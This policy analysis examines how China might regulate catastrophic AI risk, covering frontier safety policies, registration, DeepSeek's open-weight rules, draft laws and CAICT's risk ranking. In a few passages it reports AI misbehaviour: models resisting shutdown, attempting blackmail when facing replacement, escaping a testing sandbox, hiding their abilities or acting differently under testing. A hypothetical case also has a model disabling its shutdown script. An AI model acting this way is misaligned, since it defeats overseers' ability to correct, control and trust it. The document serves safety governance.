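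The delay is probably due in part to how hard it is to test for deception or self-replication. But the CAC was willing to ban excessive flattery by AI companions without a precise way to measure it, and tests of weapons knowledge could use question banks much like those that companies already maintain.

Visible harm probably matters more. Companion apps were already affecting large numbers of Chinese families when regulators acted. A survey of more than 8,500 minors found signs of dependence on AI in over 20% of them. Evidence of loss of control is newer and mostly concerns foreign models, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British testing sandbox in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. The companion rules went from draft to enforcement in about seven months, and a binding rule on loss of control could move as quickly if the leadership wanted one. But as of early December 2026,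 less than five months had passed since Xi publicly called for preventing loss of control, so it is too soon to treat the lack of a rule as a refusal.

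## Can frontier safety policies be justified as emergency preparedness?

Registration would become a check on catastrophic risk if the CAC also asked developers for a written plan for handling dangerous capabilities and the results of tests for those capabilities. Zhang and colleagues propose this and justify it as emergency preparedness, which is already part of Chinese officials' work. Four of the six authors are at Chinese universities, and the other two, Miles Kodama and Michael Chen, are at Williams College and the University of Oxford. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, the first version of their paper, appeared at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, and a longer version followed in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

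### What a frontier safety policy contains

A frontier safety policy is a developer's advance commitment to specified safeguards if its models reach specified dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues list four elements:

- thresholds, which are levels of capability that would pose severe risks without safeguards
- the safety measures the developer will take at each threshold
- a commitment to test models for these capabilities
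- contingency plans for emergencies

Anthropic's policy, for example, has had thresholds for helping to engineer weapons of mass destruction and for doing AI research autonomously. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. It activated the stricter protections as a precaution, making the model's weights harder to steal and its safeguards harder to get around.

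METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, among them the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. By December 2025, twelve companies worldwide had published one, but none of those three had. Zhang and colleagues note that eight of the twenty signatories had broken the promise, so Chinese companies were not the only ones to do so.

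On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk management policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek did this voluntarily, since registration does not require it.

### Fitting the policies to the four phases

Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for every phase of Chinese emergency management, but frontier safety policies mainly supply the first two.

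| Phase | Measures they suggest | What a frontier safety policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to thresholds; companies sharing information about threats; a direct channel to the authorities; standard benchmarks | The thresholds and safeguards |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular capability tests; watching for suspicious user queries; watching computing clusters for AI that is copying itself | The commitment to test |
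| Response and rescue | Fixing the fault; suspending access to the model; reporting the incident | Some contingency planning |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame; updated policies; exercises based on past incidents | Records of earlier test results |

They focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. This emphasis has credible support in China. They cite a 2021 article by Xue Lan and Shen Hua for the principle that good emergency management begins with prevention, and Xue has lectured the Politburo on the subject.

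Their comparison between capability tests and earthquake warnings works less well. A seismic station detects an earthquake that has already begun, whereas a capability test shows that a disaster has become possible, as a dam inspection might. Such inspections are a form of prevention and fall under every organisation's legal duty to look for hazards. Zhang and colleagues could have based part of their case on this duty, which is binding, and relied less on Xi's phrase. A company's lawyers might reply that legislators meant the duty to cover hazards such as fires and chemical leaks, not AI.

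The other two monitoring measures are closer to earthquake early warning. OpenAI has found and stopped scams, influence operations and malware campaigns by watching how people use its models. A company that operates a computing cluster could similarly notice an AI system running copies of itself without permission.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that frontier safety policies focus on prevention and neglect the institutions that would coordinate a response if prevention failed. It suggests this happens because everyone shares the benefits of such institutions while a few organisations pay for them. China may be better placed than most countries to coordinate a response, because its government already maintains command structures and rescue teams for other emergencies. However, its national plan doesn't specify who would lead in an AI emergency,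 and a company's safety policy cannot settle that.

### Two additions to registration

A developer registering a chatbot has to keep certain records and pass an assessment. Zhang and colleagues would add something to each.

The new record would be a frontier safety policy. At a minimum, it would list several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the steps the developer will take when a model reaches each one. The assessment would add tests for catastrophic risk. For instance, regulators could require developers to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk tests on every new frontier model and report the results. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether developers or the state should set the thresholds.

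A hypothetical company has trained a model that understands biology much better than its predecessor did. The company wants to launch a chatbot and then release the model's weights. With its refusals removed, the model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure about as well as a trained biologist can, but nobody at the company has tested for this ability.

Under the present rules, the company tests the chatbot on the 31 risks in the 2025 standard. The chatbot gives acceptable answers to 94% of the main questions and refuses nearly everything it should refuse, including a few questions about pathogens. The CAC registers it. Two months later the company releases the weights, and within days someone publishes a version that no longer refuses.

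With the additions, the company would have written a policy before it knew how capable the model was. Suppose its biological section has two thresholds:

| Threshold | Result that triggers it | Planned measures |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | With refusals removed, the model scores at least 60% on a test of correcting laboratory procedures | Run an uplift study; hold back the weights until it is finished |
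| Danger | Beginners using the model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory task as beginners using a search engine | Never release the weights; limit biology answers to approved users; tell the CAC |

The previous model scored 44% on the test and the new one scores 63%, which crosses the warning threshold. The company runs an uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what people could do with other tools. It recruits 60 beginners and gives half of them the model and half a search engine. Those with the model complete 5.1 steps on average and the others 3.4, a ratio of 1.5, which is below the danger threshold.

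The policy now allows the company to launch the chatbot and release the weights. The company might still wait, because a ratio of 1.5 is not very reassuring and the study was small. A better policy would have required a wider safety margin for open weights than for a chatbot, which the company can withdraw. In either case, the CAC would see the results before launch and could ask about them.

The example also shows how much depends on the choice of threshold. The company would not have run the study if it had set its warning threshold at 65%. If the state had set the threshold instead, it would have had to decide how much uplift is too much, and scientists don't agree on the answer.

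The process would also miss some dangerous models, because registration doesn't cover internal use and might not cover a company that only uploads weights. To cover those cases, regulators would have to extend registration beyond public services or put the duty in another law.

### Does the argument hold?

The case for the additions rests on four premises:

- The leadership wants systems for monitoring AI and warning of its risks early.
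- It has catastrophes in mind.
- Frontier safety policies would provide such monitoring and warning.
- Regulators already have the tools to require them.

The leadership clearly wants monitoring and early warning, though Xi has not specified whether "monitoring" includes testing what models can do.

When the first version of the paper appeared, it was much less certain that the leadership had catastrophes in mind. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on AI security's place in the 2025 national emergency plan, which is weak support for that premise. A late 2025 assessment by a major state-affiliated think tank, reported by AI Safety in China, counted against it. The think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. The latest AI Safety Governance Framework and Xi's 2026 remarks on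 loss of control have since made the premise more plausible.

However, officials may not need to be very worried to accept the proposal. Zhang and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI risk, who calls policies of this type "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. People can agree on the protections without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive. An official who expects nothing dangerous for ten years would be accepting little more than paperwork and tests, because the expensive measures would begin only if that expectation turned out to be wrong.

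### Would the policies give warning?

Zhang and colleagues concede that these policies work best against dangers people can foresee and measure. A developer won't set a threshold for a danger it has never imagined. Tests may also miss a foreseen danger if the model hides its abilities from evaluators. A high score would still be good evidence of danger, so the tests would be better at raising an alarm than at showing that a model is safe.

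Much would also depend on who runs the tests. Companies would run most of them, and they lose money if a result delays a release. Zhang and colleagues cite AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing development encourages superficial compliance. Schuett wants developers to have internal auditors, and others have proposed third-party reviews.

Chinese companies have so far published few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of these models, and only nine of those had results published by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, though Kodama doubted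 that this was happening on a large scale. Commenting on an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results, he put the chance that its tests were state of the art at less than one in five.

With mandatory reporting, the CAC would at least know which models had not been tested, but the public might not. Zhang and colleagues propose that companies keep the policy with their other registration records and report the test results, but they don't require companies to publish either. Outside researchers might therefore have no way to notice an easy test or a lenient threshold.

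Thresholds are also only useful if companies respect them when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic, which pioneered these policies, dropped its commitment to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. METR's policy director called the change more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Even if that judgment is too broad, a company can still withdraw a voluntary promise just when it would start to matter.

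Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should make these commitments binding. A binding Chinese rule would stop one Chinese company from gaining by ignoring thresholds that another respects. But it would not bind American rivals, so the leadership's fear of falling behind would put pressure on the rule, as competition did on Anthropic's promise.

Companies do sometimes stop without such a commitment. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so it can improve its safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek releases AI risk management policy; open-sourcing its strongest models will face stricter review") (刘, 2026). But a two-month delay is much easier to accept than an indefinite pause, and the same article questions whether companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial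 interests.

### Models that nobody can recall

When a model's weights are open, early testing matters more and the rest of a safety policy is weaker, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor what users ask them.

Some Chinese developers now hold weights back for testing. In August 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but attackers can use the same model once the weights are released.

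DeepSeek's policy deals with the problem more systematically. It requires separate approval for open weights, and evaluators must test the model without the filters that protect the online service. Each model then gets one of three grades for each type of risk:

| Grade | Compared with other models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
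| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the frontier | Analysis of how close the model is to unacceptable risk, safeguards, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or beyond the frontier | The same analysis must find a documented safety margin, and the committee must approve |

Because these thresholds are relative, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without being any less dangerous if a rival released an open-weight model with stronger biology skills. The company also intends to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-sourced"). Recording the cumulative contribution could correct the problem if evaluators give it enough weight.

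The policy also relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The ethics committee consists of company staff, though it may invite outside experts. Under the proposal by Zhang and colleagues, the CAC could at least ask to see the safety margin analyses.

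### Do regulators have the tools?

Kodama considers China's content rules for chatbots far more onerous than anything American or European law requires for catastrophic risk. He argues that a state that can enforce those rules can obviously also make companies write a safety policy and test whether their models help people make biological weapons.

This argument is convincing about the CAC's power but less convincing about its technical expertise. Its officials can judge whether a chatbot has insulted a revolutionary martyr, but evaluating an uplift study requires biologists and statisticians. The Shanghai laboratory has much of this expertise and could supply the tests if its competitors trust it with their unreleased models.

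An expert group that first met on 31 March 2026 shows some signs of bringing the relevant people together. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, leads it, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security evaluation. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring international recognition of test results.

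State tests could also become rigid, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed set of questions about pathogens would soon be out of date, and developers might train their models to do badly on it. The 2025 standard partly avoids this problem for content tests by requiring companies to update their questions every month. Regulators could do the same for dangerous capabilities, or let companies choose the tests and focus on checking that the choice is reasonable.

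Zhang and colleagues also cite the passage on weapons and self-copying AI in TC260's 2024 requirements as a precedent. The committee dropped that passage in 2025, so an official who opposed the additions could cite its removal against them.

### The same premises support other measures

An official who accepts that the leadership wants monitoring and early warning, and that regulators have the tools, has a reason to support frontier safety policies. But the same reasoning equally supports software that scans chatbots for rumours and alerts about insecure programs like OpenClaw. Both kinds of work are familiar, produce results that officials can report, and need no new experts.

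Only the premise about catastrophes favours capability tests over these alternatives. If officials mainly have disorder and data leaks in mind, they can reasonably believe they have already carried out Xi's instruction. TC260's emergency guidelines show how this can happen.

The framing therefore makes the proposal permissible but not a priority. Its supporters still have to argue that catastrophes are likely enough, or bad enough, to deserve some of the money and attention that now go to content and cybersecurity. It helps that the initial cost is low and that the tests would use an existing procedure.

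### Europe, California and New York

Zhang and colleagues present their proposal as part of an international trend. The table compares their description of the main features of three Western instruments with what they propose for China.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Proposal for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Published July 2025; voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Not adopted |
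| Safety policy | Required before a model goes on the market | Developers must publish and follow one | Developers must publish and follow one | Required for registration |
| Reporting deadlines | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for safety incidents | None specified |

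The EU code requires at least one risk tier beyond what current models can do, similar to the minimum Zhang and colleagues suggest. Developers must also estimate when they will pass their highest tier, which would give the authorities time to prepare. The two American laws rely more on publicity. Their fines are small for such large companies, at most $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

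In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues write that such laws generally remain valid unless Congress overrides them.

TC260's emergency guidelines are stricter on timing, since they call for immediate reports of the more serious incidents, but they are not binding. Unlike the guidelines, the EU and American rules require a plan for dangerous capabilities before anything goes wrong.

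If the policy and tests became conditions of registration, a Chinese developer could not launch until the CAC was satisfied with them. This would make the Chinese rule harder to ignore than the three Western instruments, under which a developer writes a policy and is held accountable for it later. But it would also give the CAC another reason to delay products, which companies and the industry ministry might resist.

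### Would it serve the Party's interests?

Kodama also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what Xi meant by monitoring or early warning. His own view is that a global catastrophe caused by AI would hurt Chinese people and harm the interests of the country's rulers, so the Party should want an inexpensive measure that makes such a catastrophe less likely, whatever it has said in the past.

The measure places little burden on companies as long as no model reaches a threshold. If one did, a company might have to withhold a product while its foreign competitors sold theirs, and the Party would have to weigh a possible disaster against a definite loss. Kodama's argument would still apply then, but it would require much better evidence that the danger was real.

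He also argued on diplomatic grounds that a binding law at least as strong as SB 53 might show that China was serious about safety and help bring the United States back to negotiations. He doubted that American leaders would take Premier Li Qiang's speeches about safety seriously while China's leading developers had worse practices than Elon Musk's xAI.

The comparison with xAI is less convincing now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last. American officials can still point to the better grades of Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can't claim that poor safety practices are unique to China.

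After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States agreed to set up an AI dialogue with China without waiting for a Chinese law. The dialogue was expected to end a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A law could still affect what the talks achieve. Before the summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. Someone who holds that view will discount speeches, but might give some weight to a rule that had delayed a Chinese product. China would have to publish enough about the rule's enforcement for foreigners to notice.

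### Reception in China

No Chinese agency or prominent scholar appears to have responded publicly to the proposal. This is not very surprising for a paper written in English for academic conferences. Geopolitechs also observes that academic debates about AI governance seem to have had limited influence on Chinese policy.

Some Chinese scholars have nevertheless proposed similar duties. A model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to maintain "safety risk management systems". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the legislature could go further and write frontier safety policies into a future law. A law could cover internal use and open weights, which registration largely does not cover.

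Legislators could require developers to test frontier models without passing a general AI law, for example by adding this duty to the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI. AI Safety in China reports that Zhang Linghan, an influential legal scholar who led the drafting of another expert proposal, argues that AI calls for changes across many laws. The safety standards that the National Development and Reform Commission promised in November 2026 are another possible route.

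## What other domestic arguments are made for frontier safety in China?

The emergency preparedness argument suits officials who already think in terms of disasters. Other Chinese scholars and officials appeal to national security, flexible regulation or the rule of law. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranks AI risks by urgency, and opponents of frontier safety measures can cite its ranking as easily as supporters.

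### National security

In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued that China should put existential risks from AI on its national security agenda. His essay appeared in People's Tribune, a journal managed by the Party newspaper People's Daily. According to AI Safety in China, Lu divided the dangers into defects in the technology, misuse or careless deployment, and society's failure to respond. His examples included automated cyberattacks and commanding nuclear weapons with AI systems that nobody can inspect.

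Xi's "holistic" concept of national security covers far more than military threats and espionage, so a danger to human survival fits into it fairly easily. Lu wanted an institution to coordinate safety work among the government, companies and laboratories, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* ("Blue book on AI safety governance", 2026) notes that Washington has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the government's main point of contact with industry.

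The larger difficulty is that security agencies are used to working against adversaries, and an AI system that escapes its developer may have no adversary behind it. Lu told an audience at Alibaba in April 2025 that he considered existential risk more critical than threats to national and military security. He was therefore asking security officials to take on a problem outside their usual work. He has also written about dangers that do involve adversaries, contributing the first chapter of a 2026 Tsinghua University report on terrorists and criminal groups, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security").

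Chen Yixin, the state security minister, uses the same priority for a different purpose. His article of 13 September 2026, in the CAC's own magazine, presents AI governance as part of the Five-Year Plan's goal of modernising the national security system, as Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance", 2026) notes. He lists six risks, which a financial news site reprinted in *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* ("AI development brings six major risks and challenges", 2026):

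- hostile forces using AI to mass-produce political rumours and deepfakes
- faster and cheaper cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of sensitive data
- foreign technology controls and monopolies
- strain on social governance, for example when nobody knows who is liable for an automated decision
- changes in warfare

The September list does not include loss of control. In an April 2025 essay, Chen had called for technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable", which AI Safety in China took as a sign of concern about AI escaping human control. The omission makes that reading less likely.

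Chen's warning about cyberattacks is nevertheless useful to people who want capability tests. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattacks, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. He was worried about what the models could do, even though they had caused no known harm. Dangerous capability evaluations rest on the same reasoning, though Chen applied it only to foreign models.

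He sees the danger as mostly foreign, and his proposals follow from that view. China Daily reported that he called for stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, specific AI laws, and more research on chips and software. None of these measures requires China to develop AI more slowly. Around the same time, Beijing was rejecting American calls for a slowdown (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

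Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does, and the model disables its own shutdown script in one internal test. Lu's institution would want the record of that test and might warn other laboratories. The kind of security review Chen wants might focus on whether foreign spies could steal the model and whether it could help defend Chinese power stations. The reviewers could also ask about the shutdown script, but nothing in Chen's six risks would prompt them to.

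Chen has much more power than Lu, so his version is more likely to bring money and staff. The measures his version supports would protect China from other countries' models better than from its own.

### Agile governance

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has long argued that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. A government expert committee he chaired included agile governance among its AI principles in 2019. He and his colleagues hold that regulators should match their tools to the type of risk. Under this approach, a regulator might fine a company for failing to label a video, hold regular talks with developers about a risk nobody yet understands, and require advance approval where a mistake could not be undone.

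This argument appeals to the leadership's wish to combine development with security, and companies like it because it leaves room for light rules. In their draft report *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and China's approach"), Alibaba and the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads expect China's framework to keep changing as models gain new abilities and uses.

Officials usually pair agile governance with "classified and graded" supervision (分类分级), which sorts AI systems by type and then by level of risk. The chair's statement at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai endorsed both, according to Xinhua. Zhang Hongshi, president of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, set out a fuller version in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), published in People's Daily on 1 December 2026. He proposes safety assessments, testing,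 continuous monitoring and controls on market access for high-risk uses, and lighter measures for low-risk ones. He also wants audit trails and human backup for high-risk systems, and safety requirements at every stage from development to retirement.

Zhang Hongshi begins by quoting Xi's July 2026 speech, including the monitoring–warning–response formula, and names loss of control as a risk. His essay shows that a supporter of graded supervision can easily extend it to frontier models. But he grades risk mainly by use, so his approach has the same weakness for unreleased models as TC260's grading scheme.

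Developers also struggle to turn official calls for risk grading and agile governance into practical steps, according to CAICT's blue book. AI products keep changing and reaching new users, so a company may not know what it is supposed to grade.

Agile governance works best when regulators can learn from a mistake and correct it, as they did with chatbots, which rarely caused irreversible harm. If the first serious mistake released a pathogen or an AI system that nobody could shut down, revising the rules quickly would be too late. Xue's approach could still justify strict approval in advance for such cases, if regulators recognised them before anything went wrong. Agility can also mean loosening rules, as happened between the draft and final versions of the regulation on AI companions.

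### Rule of law

Controls on market access need a legal basis, and several groups of scholars have drafted AI laws that could supply one. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), who leads the oldest of these projects, considers China's current rules fragmented, poorly coordinated and unclear about who is in charge. AI Safety in China reports that he rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, because the risks are systemic. He also thinks a law would give China more influence over international rules.

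The drafts differ in how directly they deal with frontier models.

| Draft | Date and length | Provisions closest to frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| CASS, led by Zhou Hui | Version 3.0, March 2025; about 30 pages | Licences for high-risk applications; protection for whistleblowers |
| China University of Political Science and Law, led by Zhang Linghan | March 2024; about 30 pages | Stricter supervision of "critical AI", including models above a certain level of computing power, size or use |
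| Nanjing University, led by Chen Kun | April 2026; 13 pages | Bans on certain uses; a high-risk class based partly on capabilities |

The CASS group published the first version of its model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The most useful addition since then may be version 3.0's protection for whistleblowers who report serious hazards or the deliberate distortion of safety assessments. Companies would have to set up internal reporting channels, and government departments would set up their own. If developers test their own models, an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company has hidden an alarming result.

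The draft from the China University of Political Science and Law comes closest to regulating frontier models as such, because a model could qualify as critical before anyone used it for a sensitive task. But computing power and size are imperfect signs of danger, since a small model trained on biological data could be more useful for making a pathogen than a large chatbot.

In the Nanjing draft, Article 25 bans uses that harm national security or support terrorism, and Article 26 defines high-risk activities. These include activities that affect people's lives and safety and those that might cause systemic risk through, for example, the mass spread of content, automated decisions, deepfakes or the mobilisation of the public. The list focuses more on the spread of information than on weapons or self-copying AI. The ban on using AI for terrorism does not require developers to assess whether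 their models could help carry it out.

The Nanjing scholars deliberately kept their draft short. As Concordia AI explains, Chen Kun wants a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk regulation, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. Detailed duties for frontier developers could go into the risk statute, which has not yet been written.

Zhou has also proposed going beyond his group's draft. In a late 2025 essay, he cited scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligent system could threaten human survival. He argued that, once a general AI law had passed, the State Council should get the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. He called this power a "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse.

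Few Chinese proposals go as far as giving the State Council the power to suspend AI development. That power would apply to training as well as public services, so it could stop a model that registration would never cover. But the State Council would need to know that the model was dangerous. Without compulsory tests or reports from inside companies, it might act too late or not at all.

Zhou acknowledges that legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a general law now. Zou Xuegeng of the China University of Political Science and Law describes a more gradual approach in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* ("Using the rule of law in cybersecurity to protect the healthy development of AI", 2026). He writes that China builds on existing laws, works out the details through ministry rules and court decisions, and amends the laws as it gains experience. For instance, the revised Cybersecurity Law raised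 the maximum fine for neglecting cybersecurity duties to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when the consequences are especially serious.

Zou's main examples are face-swapping and voice cloning, which produce victims and court cases that lawmakers can learn from. This approach is quicker than passing a general law, but it works much better for recurring harms than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

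### CAICT's ranking by likelihood

The think tank CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in its report of 24 November 2025. It set priorities based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

| Priority | Kind of risk | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High |
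| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Limited or not yet clear | Not specified |

The ranking gives busy regulators a reason to start with harms that are already happening. But CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, so its report does not justify ignoring that danger.

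But the method probably underrates catastrophes. Immature technology makes a near-term disaster less likely, so scoring both maturity and likelihood can penalise a risk twice for the same reason. Labels such as "very high" also hide how much severity varies. Suppose chatbot data leaks happen ten times a year and cost 50 million yuan each, or 500 million yuan a year. A disaster that would cost two trillion yuan and has a one in 1,000 chance each year has an expected annual cost of two billion yuan, four times as much. These figures are invented, but they show why a low likelihood alone doesn't justify a low priority.

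CAICT's January 2026 blue book contains evidence that should move loss of control up the ranking. It cites experiments by the American organisation Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, even after being instructed to allow it. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a test in which it was going to be replaced, and that some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

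These experiments used artificial situations, so the percentages don't show how often models would resist in ordinary use. But they tested existing models, while the November ranking treated loss of control as a problem for a future general intelligence. By CAICT's own method, both likelihood and technical maturity should now count for more. The escape of an OpenAI model in July 2026 strengthens the case.

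The blue book's chapter on challenges for industry does not rank the risks, so it is unclear how far CAICT's view has changed. The book's general approach is still practical. It describes a worldwide shift of attention from broad risks to the specific problems that hold back commercial use, and CAICT's own test results in that chapter cover hallucinations. But the book also recommends ways to catch models that conceal their abilities, such as disguising a test as a routine task.

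CAICT writes in the blue book that companies using AI can hardly calculate the probability of events such as its use in biological or chemical weapons. If nobody can estimate the probability, such events may rank low on likelihood only because evidence is lacking. Severity and the time needed to prepare would then be better ways to rank them.

### Common ground and omissions

All these arguments allow AI development to continue by default, and most depend on the state to decide which systems are dangerous. They also depend on reliable tests, because Chen's early warning platform, graded supervision and Zhou's safety valve would all work badly if officials could not tell a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

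Lu and Zhou refer openly to existential risk, and Lu did so in a journal managed by the Party's main newspaper. Scholars can therefore discuss human extinction directly. Officials have been more cautious, and the arguments with the most official support tend to address loss of control least fully.

| Argument | Priority it appeals to | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Lu on existential risk | National security | Which agency should deal with a danger that has no enemy behind it |
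| Chen on foreign models | National security and self-reliance | Chinese models that escape their developers' control |
| Agile governance | Development combined with security | Sudden or irreversible harm, and models not yet in use |
| Draft AI laws | Rule of law | Dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet put to a high-risk use, except in the draft with a "critical AI" class |
| CAICT's ranking | Practical benefits for industry | Unlikely catastrophes; the November 2025 report also omits CBRN weapons |

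AI Safety in China called the omission of CBRN weapons from CAICT's list surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of CBRN risks. Terrorism is already a concern of the state, so these weapons would be easier to add to the list than loss of control was.

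## What have Chinese AI companies and laboratories done about frontier risks?

CAICT, which left CBRN weapons out of its November 2025 report, helps run the main voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. Seventeen companies signed the first version in December 2024, four months before Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. For the next year and a half, Chinese developers published little that would let outsiders check how they were handling frontier risks. They have acted faster since August 2026. Z.ai has delayed a release, ByteDance has set up safety departments, and DeepSeek and Tencent have brought in outside testers.

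### The voluntary commitments

The first version had six commitments. Five covered safety teams, safety testing, data security, secure infrastructure and transparency about models. In the sixth, companies promised to advance research on frontier safety, including the safety of agents and robots.

In July 2025, CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, released a revised version of the commitments (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). Signatories now also promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields", assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, and take part in international discussions. Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo.

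The revision is broader but no more precise. It doesn't define frontier risks, and it no longer mentions agents or robots. A company could plausibly claim to meet the sixth commitment by studying chatbot fraud. CAICT and an industry alliance have published summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any particular company does.

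Zhipu (now Z.ai) made a more specific promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when it agreed to publish a frontier safety policy. MiniMax and 01.AI joined that commitment after the summit. None of the three was on METR's December 2025 list of developers with published policies. DeepSeek, which published a summary of its policy a year later, did not sign the commitment.

Legal deadlines seem to work better than promises at getting AI companies to publish detailed safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Chinese law has no such deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*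 (2026).

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a more precise guide for developers. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception by models, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

A red line in this framework is an outcome that nobody should tolerate. A yellow line is a specific scenario that could lead to that outcome, so crossing it serves as an early warning. To draw the lines, developers consider where they will deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

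- Green: the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control how it deploys the model.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

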